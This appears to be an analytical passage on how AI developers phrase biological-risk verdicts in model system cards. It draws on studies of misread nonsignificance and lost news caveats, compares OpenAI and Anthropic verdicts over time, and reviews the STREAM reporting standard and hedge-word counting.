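The best evidence on the phrase "no significant uplift" comes from a study of how scientists describe their own results. In *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025) examined 599 articles whose discussion sections mentioned a statistically nonsignificant result. The articles appeared in ten psychology journals in 2009, 2015 and 2021. Two researchers independently judged whether the wording suggested there was no effect.

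Murphy and colleagues estimated that between 76% and 85% of such articles made this mistake. Only 4% to 8% explicitly discussed the possibility that the study had missed a real effect. The researchers had expected the error to become rarer as psychologists learned more about statistics, but they found no statistically significant change over time.

The headline figure depends on how the researchers counted. They treated soft statements, such as "the groups were similar", as errors, which two earlier counts did not. When an article contained several statements about non-significant results, they chose the one that seemed to reveal most about its authors' understanding, which was often mistaken. The figure is therefore a share of articles, and the share of all such statements that were wrong could be lower. Three earlier counts, using different methods and journals, found the error in 38%,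 63% and 72% of articles, all high rates for trained researchers describing their own data.

Journalists and officials probably don't interpret "no significant uplift" much better than psychologists would. They may do worse, because psychologists at least know that "significant" can be a statistical term. The Batch treated the lack of a significant difference as no difference when it claimed that GPT-4 was "no more risky than online search".

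Still, the count only shows what authors wrote, and some may have understood the statistics but expressed themselves loosely. Murphy and colleagues also did not test what readers concluded. Biology trials differ too, because psychologists often want to know whether an effect exists at all. A model almost certainly makes some difference to a novice, so the important question is how much. A large enough trial could rule out any uplift big enough to matter, and "no important uplift" would then be a fair summary even if the true effect was slightly above zero.

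To justify that summary, the researchers must say what size of effect is too small to matter. None of the 599 psychology articles did this. OpenAI did define a "large" effect numerically in its quiz trial for ChatGPT agent, but that doesn't help readers who see only the later claim that novices gained no "significant uplift".

### Whether caveats reach the news and whether readers notice

Most people learn about scientific results from the news, so a hedge helps them only if journalists keep it. In *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2016) combined data on 996 press releases and 1,250 news stories to examine whether caveats carried over. For studies that had found a link between two things without showing that one caused the other, 46% of news stories included a caveat about this when the press release did,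 compared with 10% when it did not.

This comparison was correlational, since cautious press releases may have differed from the others in ways that also made journalists more careful. Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019) therefore ran a randomised trial with nine British press offices and 312 press releases, reported in *Claims of causality in health news*. They chose about half of the releases at random and proposed adding a plain statement about whether the study could show cause and effect, unless the draft already had one. They then found 2,257 news stories that resulted from the releases.

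Such statements appeared in 15% of news stories based on press releases for which additions were proposed and in 10% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. But press offices could refuse the additions, and many had begun adding caveats on their own. When the releases were published, about 40% of those with proposed additions had such a statement, as did 17% of the rest. The trial was therefore a weak test of whether caveats carry over from press releases to news stories.

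Adams and colleagues also compared press releases by their final content. The caveat appeared in 20% of stories when the press release included it, compared with under 1% when it didn't. This comparison loses the benefit of randomisation, but it is still fairly convincing because journalists almost never added the caveat themselves. The 20% rate was lower than in the 2016 study, probably because Adams and colleagues counted only explicit statements about cause and effect.

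Neither study found evidence that caveats reduced news coverage, though writers sometimes leave them out for fear that they will. In the trial, 66% of press releases with the statement received coverage, compared with 52% of those without it, although other differences between the press releases could explain this gap.

Journalists also add caution. The University of Michigan's *Journalists tend to temper, not exaggerate, scientific claims, U-M study shows* describes an analysis of nearly 129,000 news stories, in which researchers matched claims in scientific papers with the same claims in the news and compared how certain each version sounded. This finding is compatible with the Cardiff results, because a journalist can change "causes" to "may cause" and still leave out the reason for doubt.

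In *Caveats in science-based news stories communicate caution without lowering interest*, Bott, Bratton and colleagues (2019) tested whether readers notice caveats in news stories about science. In their first experiment, 164 people each read nine short science stories. Some ended with a sentence saying that more research was needed, and others added a specific reason. Across the first three experiments, caveats made the researchers seem more cautious without making the stories less interesting or harder to understand. In a fourth, journalism students in a mock newsroom decided which press releases to publish, and caveats did not affect their judgments.

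It is easier for readers to notice that a statement is cautious than to understand what the caution applies to. OpenAI's statement that the GPT-4 uplift was "not large enough to be conclusive" would probably make the company sound careful, but readers could still misread it as a statement about the size of the uplift. In Bott and colleagues' first experiment, the questions about confidence and interest could not detect this kind of misunderstanding.

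Participants in that experiment also answered immediately after reading. Bott and colleagues describe other research in which people read that gas cylinders in a closet had caused a fire, and then that the closet had been empty. Many still mentioned the cylinders when asked about the cause. A caveat that follows a vivid claim, as in TIME's article on Claude Opus 4, may likewise lose its effect over time.

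Three of the five outlets that covered the GPT-4 study kept the caveat about conclusiveness in some form. That is close to the 46% in the 2016 study, though five outlets are too few to establish a rate. Journalists may keep hedges in biology verdicts more often than health caveats because the hedges are usually part of the main sentence and so are likely to be quoted with the claim. But the Cardiff press releases came from universities, journals and research funders, and journalists may be less willing to repeat a qualification from a company describing its own product.

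Losing a caveat also has a less predictable effect on a biology verdict. In the health stories, the missing caveat usually made a finding seem stronger than it was. If a journalist drops "as a precaution" from OpenAI's verdict on ChatGPT agent, the model sounds more dangerous. But dropping "not large enough to be conclusive" from the GPT-4 verdict turns it into a firm assurance that any uplift was mild.

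## Whether the verdicts can be compared over time and between developers

Readers can treat OpenAI's verdicts as a series only if they can tell which of five things changed from one to the next: the model, the baseline, the threshold, the standard of proof or the phrasing. In date order, the verdicts seem to show a steady rise in danger. GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" in 2024, the company's models were "on the cusp" of High in early 2025, and in November 2026 OpenAI determined that GPT-6.2 met that threshold.

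In the table, "not stated" means the company's verdict omits the detail, and brackets show details from the company's other text. The GPT-5.6 wording is from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), and the GPT-6.2 wording is from the passage Mowshowitz quotes.

| Date | Model | Key phrase | Whose ability | Baseline | Standard of proof | Safeguards triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | GPT-4 | "at most a mild uplift" | Not stated (biologists and biology students) | Internet only | Unstated | Not stated |
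| February 2025 | Deep research | "on the cusp" | Novices | Not stated | Unstated | None for High |
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible" | Not stated (people with basic technical backgrounds) | Not stated (tools of 2023) | Rule-out | ASL-3 |
| May 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | ASL-3 ruled out | Not stated (people with basic technical backgrounds) | Not stated (tools of 2023) | Rule-out | None beyond ASL-2 |
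| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | No "definitive evidence" | "a novice" | Not stated (tools of 2021) | Rule-out in effect | High |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 (reasoning version) | No "definitive evidence" | "a novice" | Not stated (tools of 2021) | Rule-out in effect | High |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | "does not cross" CBRN-4 | Not stated (moderately resourced states) | Not stated | Rule-out | ASL-3 kept |
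| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | "treat" as CB-1; "much less clear" on CB-2 | Not stated (for CB-1, people with basic technical backgrounds) | Not stated | Rule-out in effect for CB-1, unstated for CB-2 | Measures for both thresholds, according to press reports |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | "treating" as High | Not stated (novices) | Not stated (tools of 2021) | Unstated | "a tailored set of safeguards" |
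| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | "determined" that they "meet" High | Not stated (novices) | Not stated (tools of 2021) | Rule-in, going by the verb | "our strongest safeguards yet" |

Only the first of these ten verdicts includes a baseline, and only three specify whose ability the company meant. OpenAI mentioned novices in all three of its 2025 verdicts but in neither of its 2026 verdicts, so readers of the 2026 verdicts depend more on the framework to learn what High means.

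### GPT-4 and ChatGPT agent

OpenAI's verdicts on GPT-4 and ChatGPT agent are about different things. The first used "mild", which describes the size of an effect, and the second used "definitive evidence", which describes how sure the company was. In January 2024 OpenAI could truthfully have written that it had no definitive evidence that GPT-4 gave meaningful help, because its trial was inconclusive. In July 2025 it could have written that ChatGPT agent gave people without biology training no clear uplift on written quizzes. Worded that way, the same evidence would have made OpenAI's models look consistently safe.

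The model changed in those eighteen months, but the published trials can't show how much more it helped beginners. The 2024 trial with students and the 2025 trial with novices differed in the participants' training, the tasks and the time allowed, and both gave uncertain results, so they can't explain why the verdict became more worrying.

OpenAI's other tests don't provide a common scale either. OpenAI tested both GPT-4 and ChatGPT agent using material from Gryphon Scientific on the same five stages of making a weapon. In 2024, human graders marked what people wrote with or without GPT-4's help. In 2025, OpenAI used another AI model to mark ChatGPT agent's own answers, and reported that the agent scored above 20% at every stage. Those scores can't be compared with the 2024 results, which measured the difference GPT-4 made to people's answers.

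OpenAI's baseline moved from the internet at the time of the trial to the tools of 2021. Its test of whether an effect mattered also changed, from a score of 8 out of 10 on a written answer to the High threshold. OpenAI was open about its standard of proof in 2025, so readers can separate that from the other changes, but they cannot tell how much of the shift from "mild" to High came from a more capable model.

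### Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent

Anthropic and OpenAI released these models eight weeks apart, and both applied stronger safeguards as a precaution. The two documents show that Anthropic's "cannot rule out" and OpenAI's "no definitive evidence" differ more in phrasing than in the degree of concern.

The companies' obligations differed, however. Anthropic's policy required it to apply the safeguards if it couldn't rule the risk out. OpenAI wrote that it had "chosen" to take a precautionary approach, which suggests it could have decided otherwise. Given equally unclear evidence about a later model, outsiders could have predicted Anthropic's response with more confidence than OpenAI's.

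The thresholds also covered different weapons. Anthropic's included nuclear and radiological weapons, whereas OpenAI had moved those two areas in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) into "research categories," for which it was still developing tests. The High label on ChatGPT agent therefore covered only biology and chemistry. OpenAI also measured a model's help against the tools of 2021, and Anthropic against those of 2023. If the thresholds had otherwise been identical, a model would have crossed OpenAI's sooner, because its help would have been a larger improvement on the older tools.

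Comparing the models themselves is harder. Anthropic and OpenAI both used versions of SecureBio's virology test, and each reported that its model beat the human average, but Anthropic gave that average as 22.1% and OpenAI as 40%. The gap probably comes from the question format. In an easier version, the model picks one correct answer, while in the version SecureBio recommends, it has to identify every correct answer.

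Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, show how much the format can matter. In its card for o3, OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on the easier version. When SecureBio tested them on the harder version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A reader of OpenAI's card would have concluded that o3 was no better at virology than o1, but the easier version had probably become too easy to show the difference. The cards for Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent don't give scores on the same version, so readers can't tell from them which model was better at virology.

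### "Treat" in 2025 and "determined" in 2026

OpenAI did not explain why it moved from treating models as High to determining that GPT-6.2 met the threshold. The best public clue is GPT-Rosalind-6, the life-science model it released 18 days earlier. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), the model has the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training) as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI changed only what the model would answer and who could use it. GPT-Rosalind-6 passed the indicative thresholds for High on three of four tests after an adjustment for refusals.

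One of these, a test of knowledge relevant to biological risk written with Gryphon Scientific, had a threshold of 80%. This is probably the tacit knowledge test in the ChatGPT agent card, where 80% was the experts' consensus score, which no model had beaten. If so, OpenAI's models passed 80% between July 2025 and October 2026, and the firmer verdict partly reflects a real change in the models' capability.

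Whether GPT-Rosalind-6 crossed the threshold depends on how OpenAI scored its refusals. The model refused 9.4% of the questions and got 78.3% right, just below the threshold. The score rose to 85.0% when OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, to allow for knowledge that safety training might hide. In 2025, OpenAI avoided most of this problem by testing a version of ChatGPT agent that rarely refused.

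GPT-6 Astra refused 29.2% of the same questions and scored 63.3% before any adjustment. A reader comparing the unadjusted scores would think GPT-Rosalind-6 knew far more, although the two models have the same weights. OpenAI also cautioned that these tests measure particular skills and do not fully assess a model's ability to cause biological harm.

The change from "treat" to "meet" in biology may be partly a matter of drafting. In its card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI (2026) called Astra its first model to "reach" the Critical level in cybersecurity. Less than two months later, according to Infobae, the company was "treating" GPT-Rosalind-6 as Critical in cybersecurity, "the same as GPT-6 Astra". If the Spanish article follows OpenAI's wording, the company used both "reach" and "treat" about one set of weights.

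Nothing in the GPT-6.2 verdict suggests that the threshold or the 2021 baseline had changed, but the verdict mentions neither the baseline nor what the threshold requires. The standard of proof appears to have changed, but the main evidence for this is the verb, so a reader cannot tell whether OpenAI had begun to apply a different standard or had only changed its phrasing.

Some press coverage kept the firmer verb. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reported that both models "reach" the High threshold in biology and chemistry. It did not indicate that this was stronger than what OpenAI had said about earlier models.

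### Where the shared vocabulary helped

A change in wording is easier to notice when a developer usually repeats the same wording. OpenAI used nearly the same sentence for GPT-5 as for ChatGPT agent and was still "treating" GPT-5.6 as High a year later, so the word "determined" stands out to anyone who reads the cards in order. If the company had reworded every verdict, readers could not have told whether a new word reflected a different judgment or just a different style.

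Software can do some of this checking. ConductAtlas, a website that logs edits to companies' documents, compared two versions of an OpenAI page containing the "definitive evidence" sentence. It found that two of 14 sentences had changed, only in their links to other documents, and rated the edit "low severity". This method works when a company edits an existing page. But each new model has its own card, so a tool that compares versions of a single page would miss the change of verb in November 2026.

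OpenAI also revises its cards after publication and keeps change logs for some of them. On the day it released GPT-Rosalind-6, it lowered one of GPT-6 Astra's scores on a SecureBio biology test from 61.6% to 59.2%. The original run had used web search, and the runs for the comparison models had not. Frameworks need change logs too. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification, and that without change logs and reasons, outsiders can't easily tell such weakening from legitimate adaptation.

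A label also has practical consequences when the evidence is unclear. Under OpenAI's framework, the company must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it releases a High model. A biologist who reads that OpenAI is treating GPT-5.6 as High can expect it to refuse some questions, whether or not the company has proof that the model is dangerous.

News reports also seem to convey the labels fairly accurately. Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) said below the headline that ChatGPT agent "might raise" the risk and that OpenAI was "treating" it as High. A month earlier, BGR quoted OpenAI's explanation that High concerns novices "with basic relevant training" and noted that o3 was below that level.

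### Where it misled

Fortune misdescribed OpenAI's High tier in two ways in the summary at the top of its June 2025 article. It said OpenAI expected some models to reach its "highest risk tier", but High is below Critical. It also said the models might enable people "with no scientific background" to create dangerous agents, but OpenAI's definition of High refers to people with some relevant training. The first mistake is easy to make because the word "High" doesn't suggest that there is a level above it.

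A "High" rating also does not correspond to a fixed set of protections. OpenAI rated GPT-Rosalind-6 as High but let it answer more questions than GPT-6 Astra, and relied on restricting access to approved organisations. That is a reasonable way to serve scientists, but it means readers can infer from the rating only that OpenAI considers the protections it has applied sufficient.

Companies can also keep a label but change its definition, as OpenAI did with "High" in April 2025, or replace the label, as Anthropic did with CBRN-3 and CBRN-4. The two companies share no terms, and a journalist who compares "ASL-3" with "High" is comparing a set of safeguards with a level of capability.

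On balance, the vocabulary has been useful to people who follow one company from one card to the next while its framework stays the same. It has been much less useful for comparing companies, or for comparing verdicts from before and after a framework was revised.

### What the STREAM standard asks for

The most developed proposal for making the reports comparable is a checklist. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies, then set out in *STREAM (ChemBio)* what a developer should report about its chemical and biological tests. They took inspiration from fields such as medicine, where standard checklists specify what a clinical trial report should include.

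STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups, some of which are alternatives:

- **Relevance:** which threat the test concerns, which results would rule the dangerous capability in or out, and an example question.
- **Construction and grading:** how many questions there are, who or what marks the answers, and how well different markers agree.
- **Elicitation:** which version of the model took the test, which safeguards were on, and how testers tried to bring out its full ability.
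- **Performance:** the scores, their uncertainty and the number of runs.
- **Comparison:** how people did on the same test and who they were, or why there is no human score.
- **Interpretation:** what the developer concluded and why, what would have changed its mind, what it expects from future models, how long staff had to consider the results, and whether they disagreed.

Each criterion has a minimum requirement and a higher one for full credit. When a detail is too dangerous to publish, a developer can show it to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish that body's statement instead. This option would suit the expert tests of GPT-6.2 Astra's ideas for new threats, for which OpenAI gave a conclusion but withheld the details.

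The criterion most relevant to the verdicts concerns what would have changed the developer's conclusion. In an invented example from McCaslin and colleagues, a company agrees in advance to raise a model's risk rating if at least three of five conditions hold. One condition is that novices do at least 30 percentage points better with the model, and another is that the model beats the average expert on two or more tests. If Anthropic had published such a rule before testing Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, readers could have checked why only one of them needed ASL-3.

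### How published reports scored

Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose companies whose reports were relatively detailed. Two of the researchers scored most tests separately, and all three settled disagreements together. They also invited the companies to object.

Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met at least partly by one or more reports, but no report came close to meeting 16 on a single test. OpenAI met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, at least partly, on its test about faulty laboratory procedures, and 8 of 22 on its long-form biological risk questions. Anthropic met at most 11 of 23 on any test, and Google at most 5 of 19.

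Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with its own earlier models, so readers could see progress but not how the model compared with people. When Reed and colleagues added human scores from other sources, Gemini beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. One of the human scores came from a harder version of the test, so that comparison favors the model.

None of the three companies gave an example question, fully described its elicitation methods or stated concretely what would have changed its conclusion. Anthropic came closest to stating this by publishing cut-offs for individual tests, but it gave no rule for combining the tests, so readers cannot tell whether a new verdict reflects new results or a new way of weighing them.

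The scores warrant some caution because all three researchers helped write STREAM and were marking reports that predated it. They acknowledged that reasonable people could score some items differently. Three reports from one spring also can't show how companies report now. The researchers had the impression that reports had become more detailed over time.

### Whether STREAM covers the verdict sentence

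STREAM requires a developer to state a conclusion and connect it to the evidence, but it does not prescribe the wording. McCaslin and colleagues limited STREAM to the quality of reporting, and excluded the quality of the tests and of "any resulting risk interpretations". A developer could get full credit with either "cannot rule out" or "no definitive evidence" if it explained its reasoning.

Their own model answer describes an invented model as "approaching but not yet exceeding human expert levels on most dimensions", a hedge about as precise as "on the cusp". For full credit on forecasts, a developer must predict when a model might reach a threshold, but a footnote allows the developer to say only that the next release might be close. OpenAI's warning in the deep research card could probably satisfy that part of the criterion without a date or a probability.

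The first version of STREAM also covers only benchmarks, which are tests that a model takes by itself. It does not score trials with people, though an appendix offers preliminary guidance on them. Such trials are the most relevant evidence for OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds for novices, since both concern help to people.

Anthropic based several of its 2026 verdicts on comparisons with earlier models. McCaslin and colleagues warn that such comparisons can have a "ratcheting" effect, in which each model looks acceptable compared with the previous one while the models' absolute level of ability becomes dangerous.

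OpenAI has used one inexpensive method of keeping results comparable, though in cybersecurity. Before releasing ChatGPT agent, it replaced its hacking challenges with a harder set, on which models scored roughly 30–50% lower. It then retested o3 and o4-mini on the new set so that readers could compare all three models. Companies could do the same with verdicts. When Anthropic replaced CBRN-4 with CB-2, for example, it could have published the verdict on Mythos 5 under both definitions to show readers how much of the result came from the change of threshold.

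### Counting hedge words

Another approach is to measure how much a text hedges. Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, did this for online tools that advise developers on whether an AI system complies with European law. They gave eight tools the same six scenarios, which produced 48 reports, and calculated the share of sentences containing at least one of 213 hedge cues. The cues came from a list that language researchers had compiled to detect uncertainty in text.

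The average was 65%, and the averages for individual tools ranged from 34% to 92%. Earlier researchers had found rates of about 13% to 23% in collections of mostly scientific writing. Tao and colleagues warn that this comparison is only a rough guide to scale, since scientific papers and compliance reports serve different purposes.

Every tool had the same scenarios, so differences in hedging came mostly from the tools. Nobody could run that comparison on the published biology verdicts, since each is about a different model with different test results. Heavier hedging by one company might reflect a more cautious writer or weaker evidence. An independent panel could distinguish these explanations by giving several companies the same anonymous test results and asking each for a verdict.

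The hedging rate is also unstable when verdicts are short. In a two-sentence verdict, it can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. The tool with the highest rate in the study also produced the shortest reports, averaging 3.3 sentences, so one hedged sentence more or less would change a typical report's rate by about 30 percentage points. Counting across a whole chapter on biology would give a steadier rate, but that rate would mostly reflect how the company describes its tests.

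Counting hedges also gives each one the same weight. In OpenAI's sentence about ChatGPT agent, a detector would pick up "could", which adds little. It would probably ignore "treat", although that verb determines whether OpenAI was claiming anything about the model. A count also would not show whether a hedge casts doubt on the danger or on the model's safety.

Human coders could avoid some of these errors by recording each part of a verdict separately, including whose ability is at issue and what action the developer took. Two people would need to code the verdicts independently and report how often they agreed, because some entries are debatable. For instance, OpenAI never called its approach to ChatGPT agent a rule-out standard, so another coder might reasonably mark the standard as unstated.

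A low count of hedges would not necessarily be a good sign either. OpenAI's verdict on GPT-6.2 has fewer hedges than its verdict on ChatGPT agent, but readers know less about the reasons for it. Tao and colleagues accept that some hedging is appropriate, and object mainly when a report doesn't make clear where the uncertainty comes from. They recommend stating the current conclusion, naming the fact that is still unknown and explaining how learning it would change the conclusion. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI could have written that it was applying the High safeguards and did not know whether novices would do better in a laboratory with the model than with the tools of 2021. It could then have said what trial result would lead it to remove the safeguards.
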